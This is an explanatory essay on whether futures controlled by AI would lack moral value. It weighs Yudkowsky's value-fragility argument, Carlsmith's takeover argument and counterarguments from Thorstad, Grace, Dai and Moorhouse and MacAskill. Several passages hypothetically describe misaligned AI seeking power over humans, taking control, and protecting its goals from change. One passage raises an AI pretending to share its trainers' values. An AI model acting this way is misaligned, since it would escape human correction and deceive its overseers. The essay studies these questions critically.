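# Value fragility: would most futures controlled by AI lack moral value?

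## The claim and the argument behind it

Value fragility is the claim that a future must meet many specific conditions at once to be worth much, so a powerful agent with even slightly wrong goals would leave little of moral value. The idea comes from debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and it is the main reason people give for thinking that a civilization run by machines could be rich and technologically advanced but still nearly worthless. It therefore bears on whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity, or whether the machines might continue to create value.

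Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known statement of the claim in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals." A goal system is the part of an agent that ranks outcomes and selects actions accordingly. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals, as when someone gives up a rule after seeing that it is unfair.

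Yudkowsky anticipates the complaint that this is human chauvinism. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who look nothing like humans, enjoy pleasures he could not share and pursue aims he could not follow. But he denies that such a galaxy would come about if nothing in its history cared about creating it. His condition concerns where the future's values come from, without restricting what the future looks like. He also thinks that omitting a single human value would make the future worthless in some cases but not in others. He illustrates the first kind of case with three thought experiments, each about a mind that lacks one human value.

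Yudkowsky acknowledges that the essay states a conclusion without its full argument, which he says is spread over about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Any list of premises is therefore a reconstruction. The closest to an official list is MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Yudkowsky restated the case with Nate Soares in 2025.

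### The basic notions

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. A patient who takes bitter medicine values the medicine instrumentally and her health, or the life that health allows, terminally. Agents with very different ends can want the same means. As MIRI points out, a galaxy full of happy beings and a galaxy full of paperclips both take matter and energy to build. So the fact that an AI gathers resources, does science and keeps itself running doesn't show that it cares about anything people care about.

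The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), with the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom argues that, on this narrow definition, the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would grasp and obey, because a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

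The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good values, but it does not tell us how likely bad values are. Readers often take it to claim more than this. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give an AI one goal or another. Arbital's explanatory page, *Orthogonality Thesis*, notes that someone could in principle build a paperclip-making AI, and could equally well build a kind one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that even if nothing forces intelligent minds to agree, the superintelligent ones that actually come to exist might still have strongly correlated motives, much as humans do.

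The paperclip maximizer is the standard example of an AI with a worthless goal. In Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a programming team's mistake produces a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Few people offer this as a forecast. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats it as a fable and finds slightly more realism in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that is given the task of maximizing human happiness and measures its success by the number of smiling faces. The paper grants that badly specified criteria are a real problem in AI.

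An unaligned AI is one that is not trying to do what humans want. Examples range from a paperclip maximizer to a system that values people's drinking green tea slightly too much, a case described in Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad also notes that some writers define misalignment by whether the AI's goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and others by whether its behavior is unintended. If "unaligned" means "has undesirable goals", then the claim that unaligned AIs have undesirable goals is true by definition and gives no information about the future. On the looser meaning, it remains an open question whether an AI that ignores human wishes might pursue something good.

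A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. On most views, a dog is one and a stone is not, so kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself. Whether an AI could be a moral patient is a different question from whether it is safe, because an AI could be dangerous or perfectly obedient with or without being able to suffer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the two questions separately in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

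Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. On this view, a planet of two billion happy people is twice as good as a planet of one billion who are equally happy. Only the sum counts, so it doesn't matter whether the happy beings are human. A total utilitarian may therefore find the idea of AI successors attractive, but should be appalled by a galaxy of paperclips, which would contain roughly no wellbeing.

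### The argument in five premises

With these notions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Once AIs control the future, their goals shape it.
2. A valuable future needs many conditions together.
3. Strong optimization for goals that omit one of these conditions tends to remove it.
4. The AIs that people build by foreseeable methods will probably have such goals.
5. Value does not arise in quantity by accident.

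The first conclusion is that most futures under AI control hold little value. The second is that replacing humans with AI is not good by default. As Yudkowsky puts it, people cannot "let go of the steering wheel" and still end up with a good future. "By default" allows for exceptions, but those who favor replacement have to explain why the AIs they have in mind would be exceptions. The five premises also don't imply that a future under human control would be good.

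Premise 1 is the least controversial, because it assumes that AIs are already in control. Muehlhauser and Helm, in a chapter on machine ethics, report that many researchers think a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that such an AI would later change its goals: an agent that now wants paperclips can foresee that losing this desire would mean fewer paperclips, so it has grounds to protect the desire. He allows for exceptions. One is an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it in a bargain, but it will adopt whatever values its trading partners reward. Another is an agent that already wants to become more compassionate, but it has a decent value to begin with.

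Premise 2 is stronger than the claim that human values are complex, but people easily confuse the two. MIRI distinguishes them. Its complexity thesis is that even an idealized version of human preferences would take a long computer program to describe. Its fragility thesis is that getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of a phone number does not reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. The comparison proves little, because a digital photograph also takes a long description, yet it remains recognizable after losing many pixels. The complexity of human values does not settle whether value is more like the phone number or the photograph, so that still has to be shown.

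Premise 3 introduces optimization, which means choosing the available outcomes that score highest by some goal. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study it with a mathematical model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In the model, researchers train an AI until its ranking of possible world states passes some test of similarity to the human ranking, then release it to optimize with ever greater power. One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which allow four outcomes. Humans score three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and score the fourth, a crash, 0. The AI gives the first three the same scores but gives the crash 1. It passes any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the outcomes, and with enough power it will crash the trains. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues prove that if humans regard no outcome as perfect, a test that tolerates disagreement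 about even one outcome will let through some AI of this kind.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had earlier found circumstances in which omitting any one attribute that humans care about from an AI's objective always ends in catastrophe. Cross and colleagues use their model to show that including every attribute may not be enough, because an AI can care about all the right things but trade them off at the wrong rates. Their restaurant agent values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, but on a fixed budget it may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

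Premise 3 is a claim about what tends to happen, so it needs more support than these theorems provide. They show that similarity to human values, even of a demanding sort, does not rule out disaster, but they don't show that disaster is likely. Each proof constructs one bad ranking that passes the test, and the authors say they have no estimate of how often training would produce one. Where the test is strict, they expect the most natural rankings that pass it to be well aligned with human values.

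Premise 4 has the same gap between what is possible and what is probable. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would do nothing people regard as worthwhile, because such a goal is unlikely to be a diverse civilization of sentient beings with interesting lives. That seems right, but nobody proposes to pick an AI's goals at random, and developers train their systems on human writing and human judgments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes only from orthogonality that training a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. Getting from "no guarantee of good goals" to "probably bad goals" takes a lot more empirical evidence, and premise 4 is the part of the argument that depends most on how AI is actually built.

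Premise 5 is a response to the hope that good things will turn up anyway. Yudkowsky argues that valuable things exist because some agent that values them acts to create them, which he sums up as "no free lunch". His own account of human origins shows that this is not true without exception. Natural selection had no goals, but it produced creatures who love their children and enjoy music, which is why he calls the stupidity of evolution "morally miraculous". A more defensible version of the premise is limited to how much value there will be after a powerful optimizer takes charge. Such an agent uses resources for its own goals, and whatever it does not value survives only as a by-product or if keeping it takes no resources. However, some by-products might matter a great deal, for instance if an AI with dull goals needed a large workforce of minds that could feel.

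### Whether AI will take control

All five premises assume that AI will control the future. Whether it will is a separate dispute with its own literature. Thorstad presents the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the leading argument that it will: powerful AI agents will become feasible; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some misaligned agents will seek power over humans; this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

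Thorstad disputes the step about seeking power. He argues that an agent won't necessarily seek something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI would have to be nearly indifferent to such things before it was willing to overthrow humanity for power. If he is right, a takeover is less likely than many fear, but this does not affect the claim of value fragility, since humans could also hand over control deliberately or gradually. Nor would a takeover necessarily lead to a bad future, since an AI with excellent values might take power and the result might be very good.

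Value fragility matters to Carlsmith's argument only at the last step, the claim that losing control would be a catastrophe. Thorstad lists three reasons someone might deny this claim: creating happy people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better, our descendants might suffer, and our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to the third. Someone who sees no value in adding happy lives will not much mind losing a populous future, even if its value is fragile.

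### Little value and negative value

"Almost nothing of worth" means close to zero, not below it. A universe of paperclips contains neither joy nor agony, and Yudkowsky calls it "dull" and "pointless". A universe full of suffering would be worse than an empty one, but an argument that value is hard to create gives no reason to expect such a universe. In the theorems of Cross and colleagues, however, "catastrophic" means that optimization drives human value to the lowest level available in their model. If the available outcomes include torture on a vast scale, that level is far worse than paperclips.

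A future with little value may still have some. Bostrom warned in 2003 of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable now but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Such a world could be pleasant. A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a single AI ruling the universe in pursuit of something irrelevant might itself be conscious, but would still waste nearly all the resources that could have gone into good lives.

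A future could hold little value either because it holds almost none, as Yudkowsky claims, or because it holds only a tiny share of what was possible. With the resources of many galaxies at stake, a future with a thousandth of the value of the best feasible one could still contain more happiness than the Earth has seen in its whole history. Showing that an AI civilization would include many contented beings therefore answers Yudkowsky's claim, but it does not show that the loss would be small.

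## What a valuable future needs, and what happens when one part is missing

Premise 2 is that a valuable future must meet many conditions together. To support it, Yudkowsky has to show that missing one condition can ruin a future that meets all the others.

### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the thesis that human preferences take a long program to describe. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value* (2016), applies it to an AI that has to do the right things with no further information from humans once it is built. The technical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity because the program more or less has to list them.

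The philosopher William Frankena drew up a well-known list of things that people value for their own sake, including happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues against shortening the list by treating some items only as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness. Free people are often happier, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would find a more effective means, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no reason to leave those brains free. A person who wants both happiness and freedom therefore has two separate values, even though the two usually go together in everyday life.

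Value fragility is a claim about how sensitive outcomes are to errors in values. Yudkowsky's examples all leave out a value. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, takes fragility to mean that slightly different value systems tend to diverge in important ways under extreme optimization. His version covers more kinds of error, including slightly misjudging how much one good is worth relative to another. It is also more cautious, because a future can differ in important ways and still be good.

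Complex values aren't necessarily fragile. Suppose a collector wants ten thousand particular stamps, each for its own sake and all equally. A full description of what she wants has ten thousand entries, but if one stamp is missing, she loses only a ten-thousandth of the value. Even a very simple preference can be fragile. If someone wants only matched pairs of gloves, a warehouse of left gloves is worth nothing to her. To show that human values are fragile, Yudkowsky needs cases in which one missing part makes the rest worthless, as with the gloves.

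### Three minds that each lack one thing

*Value is Fragile* offers three such cases. Whether they succeed depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

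Yudkowsky begins with a mind that has almost all of human morality but lacks boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind works out the best experience it can have, then replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

Objective-list theorists can easily explain what is wrong with this. A mind in a loop learns nothing after the first round, finishes no projects and gets to know nobody better. A hedonist would see nothing wrong if the experience is already as pleasant as any experience can be, because variety could not improve it. A simple desire theorist has to agree with the hedonist, because the mind wants the replay and gets it. A hedonist might still object if she thinks that exact copies of an experience count only once, so that the billionth replay adds nothing.

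We also have some reason to distrust our horror at the loop. People tend to imagine being stuck in it themselves, which would be unpleasant because they get bored. The mind in the example does not get bored, so the billionth replay can be as delightful to it as the first. Many people will still think the loop a terrible waste after correcting for this, but they should be less confident.

Yudkowsky's next case is a mind that wants the feelings humans most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, when it has done none of these. Yudkowsky compares it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like.

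Again the hedonist sees no loss. Desire theorists can normally explain what is wrong with an experience machine. A person who wants to help her friend wants the friend to be better off, so a machine that gives her only the feeling of having helped doesn't satisfy her desire. But the mind that Yudkowsky describes wants only the feeling, so a desire theorist can object to its future only by appealing to someone else's desires, such as those of humans who hoped their successors would do real science. Objective-list theorists can object directly, since the mind has no friends and its discoveries are false. But many of them also put pleasure on the list, and this mind has plenty of it. On their view, its future is much worse than it might have been, but not obviously "null", Yudkowsky's word for what remains.

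Yudkowsky also calls this future "boring and repetitive", but repetition is a separate flaw, which belongs to the case of the looping mind. If the illusions varied endlessly, with a new false discovery every morning, anyone who still thought the future was worthless would have to think so only because the experiences were false. It is hard to believe that this alone would make the future worthless if the mind were having a wonderful time.

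In the remaining case, an agent has every human value except the value of subjective experience, the felt side of mental life. The result is an optimizer without feelings that goes on making real discoveries, which nobody experiences or enjoys. Yudkowsky is not sure such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

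Hedonists agree that a universe without experience is worth nothing, because it contains no pleasure, no matter how many theorems the optimizer proves. Objective-list theorists will mostly agree, provided they think that knowledge and achievement are good only for beings that can feel. Some people disagree because they think that knowledge or beauty has value even if no conscious being ever encounters it. Desire theorists also disagree if they count the aims of an unfeeling system as desires that matter.

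The case without consciousness is therefore by far the strongest of the three. The loop and the experience machine destroy all value only if everything else depends on novelty and contact with reality, so that the parts of value are multiplied together rather than added. Yudkowsky claims that any one of several omissions would remove all value. A hedonist can agree, but her second example would be a universe of conscious beings who never feel pleasure, which she thinks is worth nothing, or less than nothing if they suffer.

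### Does every intelligent agent get bored?

One objection to the looping mind example is that no superintelligence would behave so stupidly. Boredom evolved because it was useful, so perhaps any mind without it would fail to thrive.

Yudkowsky's answer starts from natural selection, which favored those of our ancestors who left more descendants. It gave them desires for things that usually led to more descendants, rather than the aim of leaving descendants. People now want those things for their own sake, which is why couples who use contraception still want sex. He thinks the taste for novelty has a similar history. Exploring helped our ancestors survive, they came to enjoy it, and people still enjoy it when it serves no further purpose.

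Every intelligent agent needs a way to divide its time between trying new options and using the best one it has found. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. For example, suppose a traveler eats out every night in a foreign city. Dinner at her usual restaurant is worth 7 to her. An untried restaurant has a 10% chance of being worth 9 and a 90% chance of being worth 5. If she tries it, she loses 1.6 on average tonight. If it turns out to be good, she gains 2 on every later night, so her average gain is 0.2 per later night. She should therefore try it if she has more than eight nights left after tonight, and otherwise go to her usual restaurant. She can follow this rule without disliking repetition, and in her last week she can eat at the same place every night without regret.

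An agent with a longer future has reason to search longer for better options, but the search takes up a smaller share of its time. In the textbook example, a gambler faces several slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. With the best strategies, the number of times she plays inferior machines grows only with the logarithm of her total plays, so going from a thousand plays to a million roughly doubles it. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the vast majority of possible maximizers would explore efficiently for a while and then repeat the best thing they had found.

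The slot machines have fixed odds, but the world may not work that way. If rivals keep inventing new strategies, or if there is always more useful science to do, an agent that stops exploring will fall behind. Curiosity is then useful to any learner, but that guarantees exploration only while it remains useful, and doesn't guarantee that anyone enjoys it. A civilization could leave the exploring to unconscious search programs while its conscious members, if it has any, replay their favorite moment.

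A better version of the reply is that if natural selection turned a useful habit into a lasting taste in humans, training might do the same in AIs that had to explore in order to learn. Yudkowsky's claim is about the vast majority of possible maximizers, so it provides little evidence about the ones people will actually build. His own account of human boredom is some evidence that a process that rewards exploring can produce a mind that likes exploring.

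An AI would also have to like the right kind of novelty. Human boredom is selective. People don't tire of breathing, but most would tire of playing one level of a video game forever, even if the colors changed slightly each time. A mind that counted every new shade of blue as a new experience could stay fascinated for a billion years without doing anything a human would consider different. But people vary a lot in how much novelty they want, and some happily play the same card game every evening for fifty years. Boredom shows how complicated a single human value can be, but it is much less clear how much of it a good future needs.

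### How wrong do an AI's values have to be?

Each of Yudkowsky's three minds completely lacks some value. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of advanced AI, doubts that we can learn much from such cases about minds whose values are slightly off. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Grace (2019) questions the traditional argument that if people get their description of a good future even a little wrong, most of the futures that fit it will be worthless.

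Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares human values to faces. She observes that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, so one could say that faces are fragile too. But machine-learning systems that imitate photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. Leaving it out is the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. Grace thinks that forgetting boredom is likewise the kind of mistake a person makes when trying to write down human values from memory, and she guesses that writing them down this way was closer to the plan in 2009, before the rise of deep learning.

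Artificial faces have become more convincing since she first raised the question. In 2019 a writer in the London Review of Books tried to tell real faces from ones generated by Nvidia's StyleGAN system. The writer looked for flaws such as unnatural asymmetries, and scored about 80% on the first try and 100% on the next five. Ramaswamy and Chockler (2026), in *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*, report that people now generally do badly at this task. Even the best automatic detectors have F1 scores below 0.9, where 1 means catching every fake with no false alarms.

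Machines can learn to imitate complicated things, such as faces, very closely. This is a serious problem for the argument that human values are too complex for an AI to learn. But futures differ from faces in important ways. Developers have huge numbers of photographs of real faces to train on, but no examples of good civilizations spread across galaxies. A face generator has to produce a typical face, while a powerful optimizer looks for the outcome that scores highest, where small errors may matter more. And a civilization without consciousness might look fine from the outside, just as a viewer cannot tell from a picture that a convincing artificial face belongs to nobody.

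Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after careful reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to some other human. The case for pessimism therefore has to show that training errors are large enough to put an AI's values outside the region, and Grace points out that nobody knows how large that is. She allows that an AI that only pretended to share its trainers' intended values could have almost any goal, so her optimism is limited to AIs whose training does not go wrong in that way.

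She challenges her opponents to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. It is hard to see why it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or cared a little more about satisfaction relative to joy. But other slight differences might be catastrophic. Suppose an AI agrees with humans about every being that has ever lived and disagrees only about whether minds running on computers matter. The difference is tiny if we count judgments about past cases, but it affects nearly everything if nearly all future minds run on computers. Whether an error is small depends on how we measure the distance between two sets of values, and there is no agreed way to do that.

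How much an error matters also depends on whether anyone can fix it. Grace notes in her 2019 post that the usual argument assumes an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its values forever. If AIs gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether humans can correct the AIs' values faster than that influence grows. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that her objections either have answers in existing work or do not apply to a slightly different argument for AI risk. That revised argument may support worrying about AI, but if it does not rely on fragility, it gives us no reason to believe in fragility.

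### Complex values can lead to simple futures

The looping mind produces a simple future because its values are missing something. Wei Dai (2010) argues in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that an AI with the full set of human values could also produce a simple future. He imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human and one more, a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, which is matter arranged to feel intense pleasure. The alien values this orders of magnitude more than anything else, but he behaves much like a normal human as long as he has no way to do it. If the alien passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the AI fills the universe with orgasmium, even though his values are as complex as anyone's.

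Dai suspects that humans may resemble this alien more than they realize. Most of our desires seem easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, since a person can enjoy only so many friends and good dinners. A few might keep growing with the resources available, perhaps including the desire for more happy lives to exist, and those few would then shape most of the future. Suppose that 99 of someone's values can contribute at most 1 unit each, while the hundredth can contribute a million. That person would lose about 0.01% of the total if an AI ignored all 99, but nearly all of it if the AI ignored only the hundredth.

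If human values work like this, people could get almost all of what they want from a superintelligence that had only the few values that grow. Dai suggests that programmers might even be able to specify these by hand, but he is unsure whether human values do work this way. He also notes that the plan assumes that values are added together. If an easily satisfied value multiplies the others instead, the AI needs it too.

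Dai's argument makes most mistakes about human values look much less serious, but it makes a few look worse. An AI could get friendship and good food badly wrong while losing little of the future's value, then lose nearly all of it through one mistake about what to do with distant galaxies. Getting that decision right might lead to a simple future or a complicated one because, as Dai says, simple values do not have to produce simple outcomes. The aim of winning at Go can be stated in a sentence, but players have been finding new ways to pursue it for thousands of years.

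### If pleasure is all that matters

Hedonists think that value itself is simple. On their view, people happen to want most of the things on Frankena's list, but those things are good only as means to pleasure. Arbital's argument that a happiness maximizer would abandon freedom shows that people want more than happiness. It does not refute hedonism, because a hedonist can reply that in this respect people want the wrong things.

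The strength of this reply depends partly on what morality is. A commenter on Dai's post points out that complexity fits well with the view that value depends on human nature, which is complicated. Simplicity fits better with moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants. A realist can prefer simple moral theories for the same reason that scientists prefer simple physical ones.

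If the hedonist is right, designing a good AI might be easier in one way, because the right thing might be very simple to encode, as the entry *Complexity of value* acknowledges. But a target that is easy to describe can still be small. A four-digit lock set to 0000 has about the simplest combination possible, but 9,999 of its 10,000 settings leave it shut. A burglar who tries simple combinations first will open it quickly. The simplicity doesn't help a burglar who turns the dials at random, and one who is convinced that the answer is 1234 will never get in.

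Two simple moral theories can also be similar yet imply completely different futures. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. The two groups agree about a great deal in practice, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would be content to leave it empty.

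Besides, "pleasure" is a short word, but nobody knows how to define it in physical terms. An AI that maximizes pleasure needs some test of which arrangements of matter feel good. If it measures the strength of a reward signal in a chip, it might fill the galaxy with machines that register enormous scores and feel nothing. A hedonist would consider that as complete a failure as a galaxy of paperclips. But if the AI used a correct test, produced real bliss and then replayed the same moment forever, she would count that future among the best possible, while Yudkowsky would count it as a total loss.

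## How much value a flawed future keeps, on different moral views

How much value a flawed future loses depends on the moral view used to judge it. A hedonist would say the blissful loop loses none, while Yudkowsky would say it loses everything. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for a world with advanced AI, go through the main kinds of moral view and examine on which of them many different futures would come close to the best. They conclude that on almost every plausible view, only a narrow range of futures would count as "eutopia", which they define as a future nearly as good as the best one humanity could realistically reach. Even a future in which people live in peace, wealth and freedom could fall short of it.

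### Measuring a future by a gamble

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define a scale on which one future can be worth a tenth of another. Extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. A footnote defines the value of any other future F as v(F) = p, where getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and 1 − p of extinction. For example, a future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

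Economists measure the strength of people's preferences in the same way. The method works only if a moral view meets the conditions of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The view must rank every pair of gambles, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. No outcome can be so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles must not change which is better.

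The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. A eutopia is worth at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, so crossing 0.5 has no special significance. "Extinction" means the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A future in which morally valuable AIs outlived humanity would therefore not count as extinction and could score anywhere on the scale.

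Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best on that view, and easygoing if a wide range does. To make this more precise, they consider the futures humanity might get if it survives but people try no harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about. A view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of those futures are mostly great on that view. People could still reach one of these rare futures by aiming for it, and a companion essay, "Convergence and Compromise", discusses whether they would.

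### A utopia with hidden flaws

The main test case is a future called "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it. They are all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

In their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their intuitions strongly favor a guarantee of this utopia over a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, that preference implies only that the utopia is worth more than 0.1. To count as mostly great, it would have to be at least as good as a coin toss between the two. Many people would think it is,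 but Moorhouse and MacAskill end up believing that even the weaker intuition, that the utopia is better than the 10% gamble, is mistaken.

Part of their case is that serious moral flaws are easy to miss. Most societies since the invention of farming have practiced slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see that this was wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. People in a common-sense utopia might make equally serious mistakes without anyone complaining.

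A future might have the wrong number of people. The resources of many galaxies could support vastly more than a hundred billion people, so a total utilitarian would think that a utopia of that size wastes nearly all the value it could have had. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. If the threshold is 10, a life at level 8 makes the world worse by 2, even though the person living it is glad to be alive. Some total utilitarians would consider a vast population of such people the best option, while the critical-level view would count it as a catastrophe.

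Digital minds raise a similar problem. If people own them like any other software, the minds might enjoy their work and still be far worse off than they could have been. If they can vote instead, they may soon outnumber biological humans and so run everything, which would be a terrible loss if human values are distinctively important. Impatience could lose just as much value. If future people give each year's wellbeing 2% less weight than the previous year's, a happy life 500 years away will count for less than a twenty-thousandth of one in their own time. They would then use up resources that could have supported far more people later.

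These examples support the claim that often no option does well on every reasonable view. But they don't establish that any particular society will lose most of its value, because doing badly by a rival theory's standards matters only if that theory is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that religious conservatives, environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion all regard the present world as deeply flawed, though these groups can't all be right about what the flaws are.

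*The case for trying to make good futures better* claims that a near-best future needs the right answer to every important moral question. That is true only if getting the other questions right can't make up for getting one wrong.

### What multiplying does

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's strengths often can't make up for a serious flaw, because the value of a future may be the product of several factors. A world of happy, free clones might lack diversity, and a world of diverse, happy drones might lack freedom. When factors are multiplied, one very low factor makes the total low even if the others are high. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which gives an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021.

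Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible future, a mostly-great future needs at least 0.24. The chance that the product of five such factors exceeds x is

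1 − x(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln x.

For x = 0.24, t is about 1.43 and the bracket is about 4.10, so the chance is about 1.5%. The essay's official definition of the best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. By that standard, only 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions to show how much of this comes from multiplying. Each version treats the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future.

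| How the five factors combine | Average future | Best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent factors from 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Average, independent factors from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |
| One factor times the average of the other four | 0.25 | 0.79 | 20% |
| Product, all five factors always equal | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Product, independent factors from 0.5 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 14% |

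If a future's value is the average of its factors rather than their product, mostly-great futures are typical instead of rare. The conclusion that they are rare therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the factors multiply, and that assumption needs a defense.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two analogies. The first is individual wealth, which is distributed roughly as we would expect if it were a product of many factors, and people who do well on all of them end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But the way people become wealthy is little evidence of how the parts of a good future combine. The second is someone whose life goes superbly except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that her wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of the luckiest. This seems plausible, but a typical life is usually well worth living,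 so the example shows only that one problem can remove much of a life's value, not nearly all of it.

The third row may be the most realistic because, judging by Yudkowsky's three minds, consciousness seems to multiply the value of everything else, while variety and contact with reality only add value. In that row, where one factor multiplies the sum of the others, about one future in five is mostly great.

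The factors may also be correlated. A society that thinks carefully about how to treat digital minds will probably think carefully about population size too, and one run by a callous dictator may get both wrong. But even perfect correlation, which is too much to expect, leaves 87% of futures below the mark, as the fourth row shows. So correlation alone can't make a view easygoing if values multiply on that view.

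The last row drops the assumption that a factor can fall almost to zero. Whether a factor can fall that far is partly an empirical question. A free society might misjudge the balance between equality and diversity without losing nearly all of either.

The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering animals across the galaxy. It multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so the result can't be negative. Letting some factors go below zero would not fix this, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive.

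### Views on which value grows with resources

In their other argument, which does not rely on the toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows as a civilization gets more resources. They begin with views on which this maximum grows in proportion to resources. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, since twice as many galaxies can hold twice as many happy people.

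On these linear views, a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilization from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia, around a single star, would have far less.

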